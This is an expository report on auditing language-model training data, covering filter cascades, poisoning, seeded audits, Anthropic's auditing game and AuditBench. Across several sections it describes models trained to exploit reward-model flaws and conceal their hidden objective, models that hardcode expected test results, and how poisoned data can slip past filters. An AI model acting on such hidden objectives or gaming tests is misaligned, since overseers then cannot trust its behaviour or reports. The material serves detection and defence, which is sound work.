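Testing a trained model can reveal a trait that is not visible in its data, if the tester asks the right questions under the right conditions. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student model named the wolf as its favourite animal in 50.4 percent of answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9 percent when the system prompt was empty, not far above the original 8.9 percent. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a similar problem with models trained on 6,000 recipes, some of them harmful. Mixing in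 good recipes suppressed misalignment on ordinary questions, but it reappeared when a question mentioned something like a fishing trip. Testers should therefore try several system prompts and include questions that resemble the training data.

Auditors also need a control model, because training on ordinary data can produce a similar change. Training on Wang and colleagues' New York dataset reduced the share of answers naming the city from 75.8 to 3.4 percent, but training on ordinary data reduced it even further, to 0.8 percent.

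The number of questions matters too. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses 72 open questions with one answer each, and treats a model as dangerous if more than 6 percent of the usable answers are misaligned. Even if all 72 answers are good, the model could still have a misalignment rate of about 4 percent on such questions, by the rule of three.

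Diluting suspicious data with clean examples is not a safe alternative to testing, since it can strengthen a poison's effect, as in *Homeopathic Learning*.

Auditors can use provenance records, which show where each example came from, to direct these tests. For generated data, a useful record would name the exact model that wrote each response, its system prompt and any model that judged the result. An auditor could then check whether the teacher and student models are closely related, and gather the several datasets from one teacher that STIFLE needs. The published account of Olmo 3 already names the two models that wrote many of its reasoning examples. Neither is an Olmo model, which makes strong transfer less likely but does not rule it out.

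Records should also cover the teacher's own training data, because testing the teacher alone may not show how strongly it will pass on a preference. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar measured preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how their training documents had expressed the preference.

A record of which teacher model wrote or judged each example cannot show that the teacher is harmless, and an attacker can falsify the record or post generated text on the web without one. Records are mainly useful after someone discovers that a teacher has a dangerous trait. The developer can then remove everything that teacher wrote or judged and train again, without having to work out which of a million normal-looking examples carried the trait.

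## Handing over to automated filters

An auditor who finds a harmful page in C4 usually wants to remove every page like it. Reading all 365 million documents at 30 seconds each would take one person about 1,500 years of full-time work, so software has to make nearly all the decisions. These programs, called filters, range from lists of forbidden words to large language models. The slower filters usually make fewer mistakes, so developers often use fast ones to sort most of the corpus and run the slow ones only on the rest.

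### From word lists to language models

The filters that need the least compute are rules that run on ordinary processors. A blocklist removes any document that contains a listed word, and other rules check properties such as length and repetition. *Alignment Pretraining* used a blocklist to remove text about AI from a web corpus. Some terms, such as "Skynet" and "OpenAI", were enough to remove a document by themselves. Others counted only in pairs, such as "robot" and "dangerous", but the two words could be anywhere in the document. The list flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data and 7.9 percent of the mid-training data. One flagged document is a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a course on networking and mentions conflict between humans and another intelligent species only at the end.

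A small classifier is a neural network, typically with a few hundred million parameters, that learns from labelled examples and scores each document. It uses context, so it can learn to separate a news report about a virus from laboratory instructions for growing one.

Probes are simpler classifiers that take a language model's activations as input instead of the text. The probe needs almost no computation, but the language model has to process every document first.

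An LLM judge reads each document along with a written definition of what to remove. The auditor can change the definition by editing a sentence, without labelling new examples, but an LLM judge is the most expensive automated method.

In a cascade, each filter passes only the doubtful documents to the next. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built one to remove biology text related to biological weapons. They used a language model to compile a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers. Of 410 million documents, 91.6 percent contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the corpus. A small classifier scored the others and removed those above a threshold. A developer could add a third stage by deleting only the highest-scoring documents at the second stage and sending the middle range to an LLM judge.

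A bad document that the blocklist clears never reaches the classifier. If the blocklist catches 98 percent of the bad documents and the classifier catches 95 percent of those it receives, the cascade catches 93 percent. The first filter therefore needs high recall, even if it raises many false alarms. In one test, O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist had a recall of 98 percent and a precision of 44 percent, which suits a first stage.

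### What filtering C4 would cost

O'Brien and colleagues filtered about 499 million pretraining and mid-training documents in a day and a half on 80 GPUs. At the same rate, filtering C4 would take about 2,100 GPU-hours, or about $6,000 if an hour costs $3. The table's cost estimates for probes and judges scale up the cost per preference pair in Goodfire's study of harmful compliance, described earlier.

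| Method | Approximate cost for 365 million documents |
|---|---|
| Blocklist, then a small classifier on 8.4 percent | $6,000 |
| The same, then an LLM judge on 1 percent | $11,000 |
| Probe on every document | $29,000 |
| LLM judge on every document | $480,000 |
| People reading every document, at $20 an hour | $61 million |

These estimates could be several times too high or too low, because prices change and the documents used for the estimates differ in length from those in C4. The relative difference between the methods is more reliable. In O'Brien and colleagues' project, a 70-billion-parameter judge used roughly 300 times as much computation per document as the small classifier.

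Preparing the classifier, which included generating and labelling examples, took more than twice as much computation as running the filters. But a developer needs to prepare the classifier only once, however large the corpus. Preparation and filtering together took 0.83 percent of the computation for training one model.

### Why most flagged documents can be harmless

Suppose a filter has 95 percent recall and wrongly flags 1 percent of good documents. If 1 percent of C4 is bad, the corpus has 3.65 million bad documents, and the filter catches about 3.47 million of them. It also flags about 3.61 million of the 361 million good documents. Its precision is therefore 49 percent, although it classifies nearly 99 percent of the corpus correctly.

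Precision falls much further when the problem is rare. If C4 had 250 bad documents, the same filter would catch about 238 of them but also flag about 3.65 million good ones, so only about one in 15,000 flagged documents would be bad. Reading all the flagged documents would take one person 15 years.

The filter still helps an auditor who only wants to see what the bad documents look like, because they are 95 times as common in the flagged pile as in the whole corpus. By the rule of three, the auditor would have to read about 46,000 flagged documents for a 95 percent chance of seeing a bad one, which would take about ten weeks, compared with 18 years without the filter.

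If an LLM judge is added as a second filter, with the same error rates as the first and independent mistakes, it will reduce the 3.65 million flagged documents to about 36,700, including 226 of the bad ones. One person could read those in about eight weeks. In practice, both filters will often misclassify the same unusual documents, so more documents will probably remain.

The developer can also delete every flagged document unread, which removes only 1 percent of the corpus. About 12 of the 250 bad documents would remain. If these were poisoned, they would probably be too few to matter, since the attack in Souly and colleagues' experiments failed with 100 poisoned documents. An attacker who expected such a filter would have to plant about 5,000 documents for 250 to survive.

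This calculation assumes that the filter can detect the poison. Reaching 95 percent recall normally requires examples of the poison or a good description of it, which the developer won't have if nobody has discovered the attack. An attacker can also test drafts against similar filters and post only those that pass.

### Writing the definition and setting the threshold

People still have to decide what the filter should remove. "Dangerous biology" could include a school lesson on how viruses spread, a history of germ warfare and a method for making a virus more infectious. O'Brien and colleagues avoided making this decision themselves by using a collection of papers that experts had already sorted. They acknowledge that definitions used in practice usually leave grey areas that people can exploit.

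Someone then has to label examples, and a filter may work only on text that resembles them. O'Brien and colleagues' expert-sorted examples were nearly all scientific papers, but a web corpus can present the same facts in a lecture or an exam, so they had a language model rewrite papers in these forms. They also put all versions of a paper in either the training set or the test set, so that the classifier would not be tested on a paper after training on another version of it.

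The *Alignment Pretraining* team labelled 529 documents and adjusted its blocklist until it caught all 230 that showed AI or other intelligent beings in conflict with humans. This result is weaker evidence than it looks because the team tuned the list on the same documents it used to measure recall, and found many of them by searching for science-fiction terms. Both the sample and the blocklist could miss a story about a treacherous machine that used none of the usual words.

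The labelled sample also shows how the choice of threshold affects the results. Suppose an auditor has labelled 200 bad documents and 10,000 good ones and runs a classifier on them. The table shows invented results, with the last two columns calculated for C4, assuming 1 percent of its documents are bad.

| Remove if score is above | Bad documents caught | Good documents flagged | Precision on C4 | Documents removed from C4 |
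|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 120 (60%) | 10 (0.1%) | 86% | 2.6 million |
| 0.5 | 170 (85%) | 50 (0.5%) | 63% | 4.9 million |
| 0.1 | 190 (95%) | 100 (1%) | 49% | 7.1 million |
| 0.01 | 198 (99%) | 500 (5%) | 17% | 21.7 million |

The right row depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A developer removing weak writing might choose 0.9, since a few bad essays do little harm. For weapons-related text, losing 21.7 million documents to catch 99 percent of the bad ones may be worthwhile. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so they set their threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. They scored long documents in pieces and removed the whole document if any piece scored above the threshold.

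The sample needs far more good documents than bad ones because small differences in the false-alarm rate matter so much. By the rule of three, a filter that flags none of 300 good documents could still have a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. On C4, it would then wrongly flag more than 3.6 million documents.

### Sampling both piles

To estimate a filter's recall, the auditor has to sample what it kept as well as what it removed, as with a search. Lawyers who search documents for a court case use the term elusion for the share of discarded documents that are relevant, and they estimate it with an elusion test, which means reading a random sample of the discarded documents. The equivalent test for a data filter is to read a random sample of the data it kept and estimate the share it should have removed.

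Low elusion does not guarantee high recall, although people often confuse the two, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues. In the example with 1 percent prevalence, the filter misses about 182,500 bad documents among the 358 million it keeps. Elusion is 0.05 percent and recall is 95 percent. But if C4 had contained only 250,000 bad documents, a filter with the same elusion would have missed nearly three quarters of them.

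Lawyers often read 2,399 documents for this test, because that number gives a margin of error of 2 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls this an "odd fixation". A margin of 2 points is useless when the true figure is 0.05 percent, and a sample of 2,399 would contain about one bad document. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) concludes that samples this small may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success.

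A larger sample gives a usable estimate of recall when the problem is common. Suppose the auditor reads 500 removed documents and finds 245 bad ones, then reads 6,000 kept documents and finds 3. Scaling these counts to the full corpus gives about 3.47 million bad documents removed and 179,000 missed, so recall is about 95 percent. Allowing for chance in the three missed documents, it could be from 87 to 99 percent. The reading takes about 54 hours. If the whole corpus held only 250 bad documents, no sample of practical size would help, and the auditor would have to plant known examples and count how many the filter catches.

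The test can also mislead when people have read some of the documents. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article by a consultant on legal document searches, gives an invented example with 5 million documents. Reviewers mark 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and leave the other 4 million unread. A sample suggests that the unread pile has 80,000 relevant documents, which puts recall at 76 percent. But further samples show that the reviewers were wrong about 10 percent of the documents they marked relevant and 40 percent of those they marked irrelevant. The review has therefore found only 225,000 of the 605,000 relevant documents, a recall of 37 percent.

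The same problem occurs in real reviews. For *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024) had ten barristers search 169,000 documents from an Irish lawsuit over a failed insurer. The elusion test gave improbably high recall figures. In one case, according to ACEDS, it gave 91 percent, while sampling every pile gave 55 percent. Two of the researchers had developed a rival to the software whose makers recommended the elusion test, and the ACEDS article's author advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks. Even so, a sample of unread documents cannot reveal mistakes in the documents people have read.

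An auditor whose team reviews flagged documents should sample the ones reviewers restored to the corpus, as well as those the filter removed and those it never flagged. It also helps to mix the samples, so that readers don't assume a document is harmless because they know which group it came from.

### What filtering changes in the model

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. They gave the models two tests made up of biology questions that indicate weapons-related knowledge, using a version of each test that makes guessing harder. The multiple-choice test presents all four answers together, while the other has the model rate each answer separately. Random guessing scores 25 percent on both.

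| Filtering in pretraining | Filtering in mid-training | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Cascade | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Cascade | Cascade | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

All three filtered models fell to about chance on the harder test, with little or no loss of general ability. The differences among them are too small to show which approach is best. The higher multiple-choice scores may partly reflect tricks for spotting likely answers.

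The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. Even after fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filters had removed, the filtered models still had less of that knowledge than models with other safeguards. The team had added those other safeguards after pretraining, and they weakened quickly even under fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text. But the filtered models did well when the team put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, so filtering offers less protection if a model can search the web.

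Filtering seems less effective against general tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on it. They suggest that a model learns precise facts from a small set of documents but can pick up a tendency from many sources, and that it may need some bad examples to recognise what to avoid. This explanation is speculative, but it fits Rosser and Lee's finding that filtering Olmo 3's fine-tuning data did not remove most of its behaviours.

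*Alignment Pretraining* is a partial counterexample. The team gave 6.9-billion-parameter models a scenario and two possible actions, one of which served the AI against its developers' wishes. A model trained on unfiltered text chose that action 45 percent of the time, and a model trained after most text about AI was filtered out chose it 31 percent of the time. On a separate set of questions, filtering lowered the rate from 40 to 22 percent.

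Adding text worked better than removing it. When the researchers left the corpus unfiltered but added invented documents about AI systems behaving well, making up about 1 percent of the data, the rates fell to 9 and 6 percent. The documents described situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second, so the model had learned more than specific answers. Also filtering the corpus brought a small further improvement, which largely disappeared after fine-tuning and preference training.

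The evidence comes from one training run per condition and from two-choice questions, which may not predict what a model does in a long task. If the result holds, an auditor should also consider what a corpus lacks. A filter can't supply missing examples, and one that removes every story about a dangerous machine also removes those in which the machine makes the right choice.

### Whose writing filters remove

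The 1 percent of good documents that a filter removes by mistake may come disproportionately from one group of people. The best-known example is C4, whose makers removed every page containing a word from a list originally compiled to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined 100,000 of the removed pages and found that only 31 percent were in clusters of largely sexual content. Other clusters were about medicine, science, law and politics.

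The list removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent of those in White-aligned English. It was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. In a sample of removed pages containing the word "gay", 36 percent were neither offensive nor sexual, and some were about same-sex marriage.

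Newer filters have a similar bias. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for African American Language in 12 open corpora and found it in as few as 0.007 percent of documents. They then ran 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality on equal numbers of web pages in this variety and in White Mainstream English. Thirteen were more likely to remove the African American Language pages.

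The software that identified the dialect is unreliable on web pages. Native speakers read some of the C4 documents it had labelled as African American Language and often found no features of the dialect. Many of these documents were lists of search terms and rappers' names. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* used the same software, so the 42 percent probably includes some such pages. However, Deas and colleagues also counted grammatical features of the dialect with a separate program and found that the blocklist had made every one of them rarer.

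The texts that remain in C4 can also misrepresent speakers of African American Language. The readers thought 51 percent of the texts in which they found features of the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some of these were company advertisements imitating the dialect. Readers judged about a quarter of the remaining texts to reinforce stereotypes, although they barely agreed on which ones.

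An average error rate can hide this kind of harm. Suppose a dialect makes up 1 percent of the good documents in a corpus, and a filter wrongly removes 10 percent of those documents but only 0.9 percent of the other good ones. The overall false-alarm rate is about 1 percent. The auditor will notice the difference only if she checks a separate sample of the dialect, preferably with readers who speak it.

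### Agents that choose the data

AI agents can now do some of the work of designing filters. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a pool of 665,000 fine-tuning examples, most of which paired images with text. In each of ten rounds, an agent chose 10,000 examples, and software trained a model on them and reported the model's benchmark scores. The agent could use the scores to revise its method for the next round.

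The best agent, Claude Code, averaged a score of 33.7. Random selection scored 31.9, two published selection methods scored 33.2 and 33.3, and training on the full pool scored 37.1. Agents rarely failed to complete a round, but they mostly made small adjustments, such as taking more examples from one source. Only 27 percent of Claude Code's rounds tried a new kind of method. When Kang and colleagues required it to adapt a published method in each round, that share rose to 67 percent and the best score rose to 34.9.

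These results show that agents can improve a benchmark score by choosing data, but the experiment didn't measure whether they can audit data for safety. An agent rewarded for benchmark scores could drop a dialect or a subject that the benchmarks don't cover, and the loss wouldn't show in its scores. Kang and colleagues recommend that people or other programs review any dataset an agent has selected.

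### Dividing the work

Better filters will not catch everything. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Some data, such as the number lists in the previous section, contains almost nothing in its text that a filter could detect. The table matches each kind of problem with the methods that suit it best.

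| Problem | Best human method | Best automated method | What remains uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, templates and repeated text | Browse a map and read a few documents from each odd group | Rules and duplicate removal | Reworded copies and fluent machine-written pages |
| Text in the wrong language | Have a fluent speaker read 100 random lines | Language-identification software | Closely related languages, and languages with no available reader |
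| Harmful text on a known subject | Write the definition and label examples | Blocklist, then classifier, then LLM judge | Coded wording and short passages in ordinary documents |
| Wrong labels | Read the most doubtful examples | Ranking by disagreement with a model | Errors the model shares |
| Unwanted patterns in preference data | Read the pairs behind each pattern | Statistics on traits of chosen and rejected responses | Rare traits, and faults in both responses |
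| Poisoned data with a known phrase | Recognise the phrase in a model's output | Exact search of the whole corpus | Reworded examples and other triggers |
| Poisoned data with an unknown trigger | Compare similar examples from one source | Duplicate removal and LLM judges, neither reliable | Most examples that look normal and differ from each other |
| Normal-looking data that carries a hidden trait | Trace where the data came from | Tests of the trained model | Traits that nobody thinks to test for |

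## Testing an audit with problems planted in advance

An audit that finds no problems is reassuring only if it would have found any that existed. The auditor can't tell this from her own results, because she doesn't know what she missed. But a colleague can hide known problems in the data before she starts and count how many she finds. This is called seeding.

### Estimating recall from planted items

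Suppose the colleague plants 20 poisoned examples in a fine-tuning dataset and keeps a list of them. The auditor works as usual, without knowing how many there are or what they look like, and finds 14. Her estimated recall is 14/20, or 70 percent. The estimate is rough because 20 is a small sample, and the 95 percent interval runs from 46 to 88 percent. If she had found 140 of 200, the interval would run from about 63 to 76 percent.

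If the auditor also finds 35 real problems, the estimated total is 35 / 0.7, or 50, so she has probably missed about 15. Over the interval for recall, the estimated total ranges from about 40 to 77.

If she finds the 14 plants but no real problems, the dataset may be clean, or she may have missed the problems it contains. At 70 percent recall, she has a 30 percent chance of missing a single poisoned example and, if there are three, a 2.7 percent chance of missing them all. At 46 percent recall, the chance of missing all three is about 16 percent. These figures assume that she finds or misses each example independently. If the three are near-copies, she may well miss them all for the same reason.

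Planting the examples before any filtering also shows whether the filter or the auditor missed them. Suppose the filter passes 17 of the 20 to the auditor and she recognises 14 of those. The filter's recall is then 85 percent and hers is 82 percent, so improving only one of them would still leave many of the misses. To test only the auditor, the colleague can put the planted examples directly into the pile she reads. Either way, he has to remove them all before training.

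### Why plants must resemble real faults

The calculation assumes that planted problems are as hard to find as real ones, but they are often easier to find. The dataset cartography classifier found every planted label error but probably missed most of the real ones. The planted errors in the MNIST study and Goodfire's goblins were also unusually easy to find.

Nobody knows what an undiscovered attack looks like, so the colleague should plant several kinds of problem and report the recall for each. This requires planting more problems in total. If he plants 20, five of each of four kinds, and the auditor finds all five of one kind, her true recall for that kind could still be as low as 55 percent.

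The planted problems also shouldn't share an accidental feature that real problems lack. If one language model writes them all, they may have the same style or reuse the same invented names, as happened in the best-known test of an audit.

### Anthropic's auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes a contest in which four teams investigated a model with a planted fault. A separate team had trained the model, a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and told the investigators nothing about the fault.

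The model's hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when users would not want it. To create this objective, the researchers invented 52 flaws in reward models. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes that included chocolate, even when it didn't suit the dish, and lower scores to answers that recommended seeing a doctor. The researchers trained the model on artificial articles, memos and chat logs that presented the flaws as the findings of an Oxford study. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the flaws and for concealing its reasons.

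The model also began to exploit the other five flaws more often, although nobody had rewarded it for that. When it read a news article about a newly invented flaw, it sometimes exploited that one too. The researchers took this as evidence that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits.

Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data. The pretraining sample had 4.5 million text sequences, of which 0.01 percent, or about 450, were planted documents about the flaws. The teams also received about 70,000 fine-tuning examples and 10,000 high-scoring responses from reinforcement learning. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers.

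To succeed, a team had to explain why the model often ended poems with a verse about the poem itself, and list more than 90 percent of the related behaviours. The table gives the hours each team worked before discovering that the model had learned about the invented flaws, after which finding the rest was easy.

| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model and data | An SAE feature | 1.5 |
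| 2 | Model and data | Odd behaviour, then an SAE feature | 31 |
| 3 | Model and data, but no SAEs | Hints in the model's answers, then keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | No discovery | More than 70 |

Team 1's success came from one researcher working alone. The instructions mentioned "potentially concerning" behaviour, so the researcher gave the model a sentence describing an AI with such behaviour and looked at which SAE features became active. The researcher went through almost 200 features before finding one whose training examples were the planted documents. These were the features active on the sentence's final full stop, and the researcher would have found the right one much sooner by looking at those active on the word "behaviors".

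Team 2 first talked to the model and listed its oddities, such as adding a film recommendation to an unrelated answer. They found a feature that was active at these abrupt changes of subject and examined similar features. One led them to 44 fine-tuning examples in which the researchers had accidentally left the model's private planning notes. The team used the label on those notes to draw out more odd behaviour, then gave the model a list of everything they had seen. The eighth most active feature as the model read that list led the team to the planted documents.

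Team 3 wrote the beginning of the model's answer, as if the model were planning privately and reminding itself what not to mention. Over hundreds of attempts, some continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for those terms when another search succeeded. They had noticed two invented people in a reinforcement learning example and searched the pretraining sample for their names. One name, Carlos Mendoza, also appeared in a planted document, because the language model that wrote the documents tended to reuse it. Marks and colleagues consider finding the document through a reused name an accident of the experiment, and think the planned search would have worked immediately.

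### Why the teams were faster than random reading

One in 10,000 sequences was planted. By the rule of three, someone reading sequences at random would have to read about 30,000 for a 95 percent chance of finding a planted one, which would take 250 hours at 30 seconds each. The successful teams took between 1.5 and 31 hours, including time spent on false leads.

They were faster because they had clues about where to look, mostly the model's odd answers and internal features, which led them to a tiny part of the data. No team succeeded by browsing the pretraining sample until something looked wrong. But clues from the model were not enough for team 4, which identified less than 15 percent of the behaviours. It could not check, for example, whether somebody had simply trained the model to behave oddly, whereas the other teams could see that much of the odd behaviour was missing from the training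 examples.

Marks and colleagues later tested how well simple searches would have worked. A search was useful if a person would have to read only a few results to find a planted document. Half of the documents containing "AI model" were planted, as were one in four of those containing both "Python" and "CamelCase" and one in seven of those containing "reward hack". But fewer than one in 400 of those containing both "movie" and "recommend" were planted. The researchers judged keyword search unlikely to succeed on its own, but useful to an auditor who already has some clues.

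They rated embedding search more highly. A search for "Recommending popular movies" returned a planted document in 32nd place, and a search for the habit of writing numbers with decimal places returned one first. A search for team 1's sentence returned one in 20th place, using a small embedding model unrelated to the model under investigation. An auditor could plausibly have solved the game by noticing a few odd answers and searching for a description of them. Team 1's result is therefore weaker evidence for SAEs, because the same sentence would have worked with a method that needs much less compute.

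SAEs did have an advantage when the auditor had an example of the behaviour but no description of it. Embedding search usually failed when the query was one of the odd answers, such as an omelette recipe with chocolate. For that recipe, an SAE feature linked to the planted documents ranked 18th out of a million.

The researchers also grouped the pretraining sample into clusters and had a language model name each one from ten documents. With 200 clusters, no cluster was about the planted documents. With 1,000, one was named "Research documenting systematic biases in AI reward model preferences". An auditor could read 1,000 names in under three hours at ten seconds each, but would still have to recognise that this one mattered. Marks and colleagues concluded that clustering made the documents about ten times easier to find, but was not enough to solve the game by itself. The researchers knew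 the answer when they ran all these tests, so a team that didn't know it might have chosen worse searches.

### How far the result applies

The game was easier than many real audits. The planted documents stated the model's hidden objective outright, while a real model may learn an objective from many texts that never mention it. Marks and colleagues doubt that keyword searches would help with real pretraining data. The planted documents also appeared one after another within a sequence, so anyone who found one found several at once. The model learned from them in a separate stage after its main training, which may have made the objective easier to elicit.

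Training the model to hide its objective made the game harder, perhaps unrealistically so. But that training was short, and future models may be better at hiding their objectives.

The game also can't show which tools are best. The four teams differed in size and background, and chance strongly affected which leads they followed. Even the conclusion that access to data leads to success is based on only three teams. By the same calculation as for planted examples, three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37 percent.

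Outsiders can now practise auditing on a similar model. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same artificial documents and released both the model and the data. They used DPO instead of reinforcement learning, and their training was more effective at preventing the model from revealing the secret. When the prompt described the assistant from outside and began to explain its odd behaviour, 11.4 percent of the original model's continuations revealed the secret, compared with almost none in the replication.

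One SAE feature was active both when the new model exploited many different flaws and when it read the planted documents. The SAE came from the ordinary version of Llama, so an auditor may not need to train one on the suspicious data. However, the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects, and the researchers did not run a contest to see whether an auditor would have noticed it.

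Others have used the released model to test new methods. *Split Personality Training* (2026) adds a second persona that comments honestly after the model has answered. When tested on the released model, the method detected the hidden behaviour and identified the flaw.

### When a useful tool does not help the auditor

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) instead used an AI agent that starts afresh each time. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The team repeated this 16 times for each pairing of a model with one of 13 sets of tools.

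The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs when it could only hold ordinary conversations with the model. Letting the agent write the start of the model's answer, or have the model continue plain text, made no difference. Success rose to between 52 and 58 percent when another language model generated many varied prompts for the same techniques and returned all the results. SAEs gave little benefit on average. One technique meant to make the model more honest reduced success to 22.3 percent.

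Several tools produced good evidence in separate tests but did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it:

- The agent often left a tool unused. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation, it never tried it.
- Some tools distracted the agent. The honesty technique made models confess to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating them.
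- The agent could see the evidence and still not guess what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the expected test results. An SAE showed features about the format of programming problems, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles.

The results also depended heavily on how the team had trained the models. The hardest group had learned from example conversations and had the strongest training against confessing. On these models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. The agent was a fairly small model, and a stronger one might use the tools better.

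AuditBench did not give the agent any training data, so its results are not direct evidence about maps or search engines. But a map could fail in the same ways. An auditor may never open it, may spend a week on harmless clusters, or may see the poisoned cluster and mistake it for spam. Testing whether the map separates known bad documents from good ones would not reveal these failures, so the test has to include the auditor.

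### People miss more when targets are rare

Even a good reader may miss a larger share of bad documents when they are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. They usually study it with visual search, in which people look for a target among similar items, such as a T among Ls. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 percent of targets when 50 percent of displays contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

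Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 breast scans with known cancers and 50 normal scans to the everyday work of 14 radiologists. They spread the scans over nine months, so that only about 1 percent of all the scans the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30 percent. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed only 12 percent of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

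The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways, but Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they thought they were reading real patients' scans. The study is also a real example of seeding, and it estimates the clinic's recall at 70 percent (95 percent interval about 55 to 82 percent).

Very rare targets may be even harder to spot. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a luggage-screening phone game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

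Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people distinguish targets from other items about as well when targets are rare as when they are common, but want stronger evidence before reporting one, with no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect may be exaggerated. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

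These experiments used pictures, and the effect may be different for documents. If it is similar, a trial in which half the documents are bad will overstate how well a reader will do in the audit. Missing bad documents also increases the amount of reading needed. If a share p of the documents are bad and a reader recognises a share s of those, she needs to read about 3 / (p × s) documents for a 95 percent chance of recognising at least one. In the auditing game's data, a reader who missed 30 percent of planted documents would need to read about 43,000 documents instead of 30,000, which would take 357 hours instead of 250.

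### What helps people notice rare items

Many obvious remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the display they had not looked at. Studies disagree on whether a second reader reduces the effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only one, a short burst of frequent targets with feedback, increased the detection of rare targets. It also increased false alarms.

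Becker and colleagues scattered planted targets through the task instead. Their 102 participants searched for a T that appeared in 10 percent of displays. Adding displays with a T, each followed by a message pointing it out, helped participants find more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed rare. Scattering the planted targets worked about as well as showing them in a single burst.

The benefit did not extend to targets that looked different. When people searched for both a T and an O but every planted target was a T, they got better at finding the T but not the O. In a version with eye tracking, people looked first at items that resembled the letter planted more often. An auditor who regularly sees planted spam may therefore get better at finding spam but not poisoned code.

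Airport security software already inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, tells screeners when they have spotted one, and tracks how many they find. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item was associated with a stronger effect, perhaps because it mostly confirms that nothing was there. It is probably better to give feedback only when a reader has found or missed a planted problem.

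Planting many items to keep readers alert also affects the recall estimate. If one document in 20 is a plant, readers will probably find a larger share of the bad documents than they would in the original data, so the estimate applies only while the planting continues. A filter can make bad documents more common in what readers see without causing this problem. If bad documents make up one in 10,000 of the corpus but one in 100 of the flagged documents, readers have less to read and may also be less likely to overlook the bad ones.

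### Few comparisons of audits with and without visual tools

Few controlled studies compare audits done with and without a visual tool. Neither the Texture study nor the MNIST study had a control group. The closest comparison in the auditing game is between the teams that could use SAEs and the one that could not, though SAEs are not themselves a visual display. The team without SAEs took longer than team 1 but less time than team 2. Marks and colleagues say they would need more blind contests to be confident that looking inside the model helps in practice.

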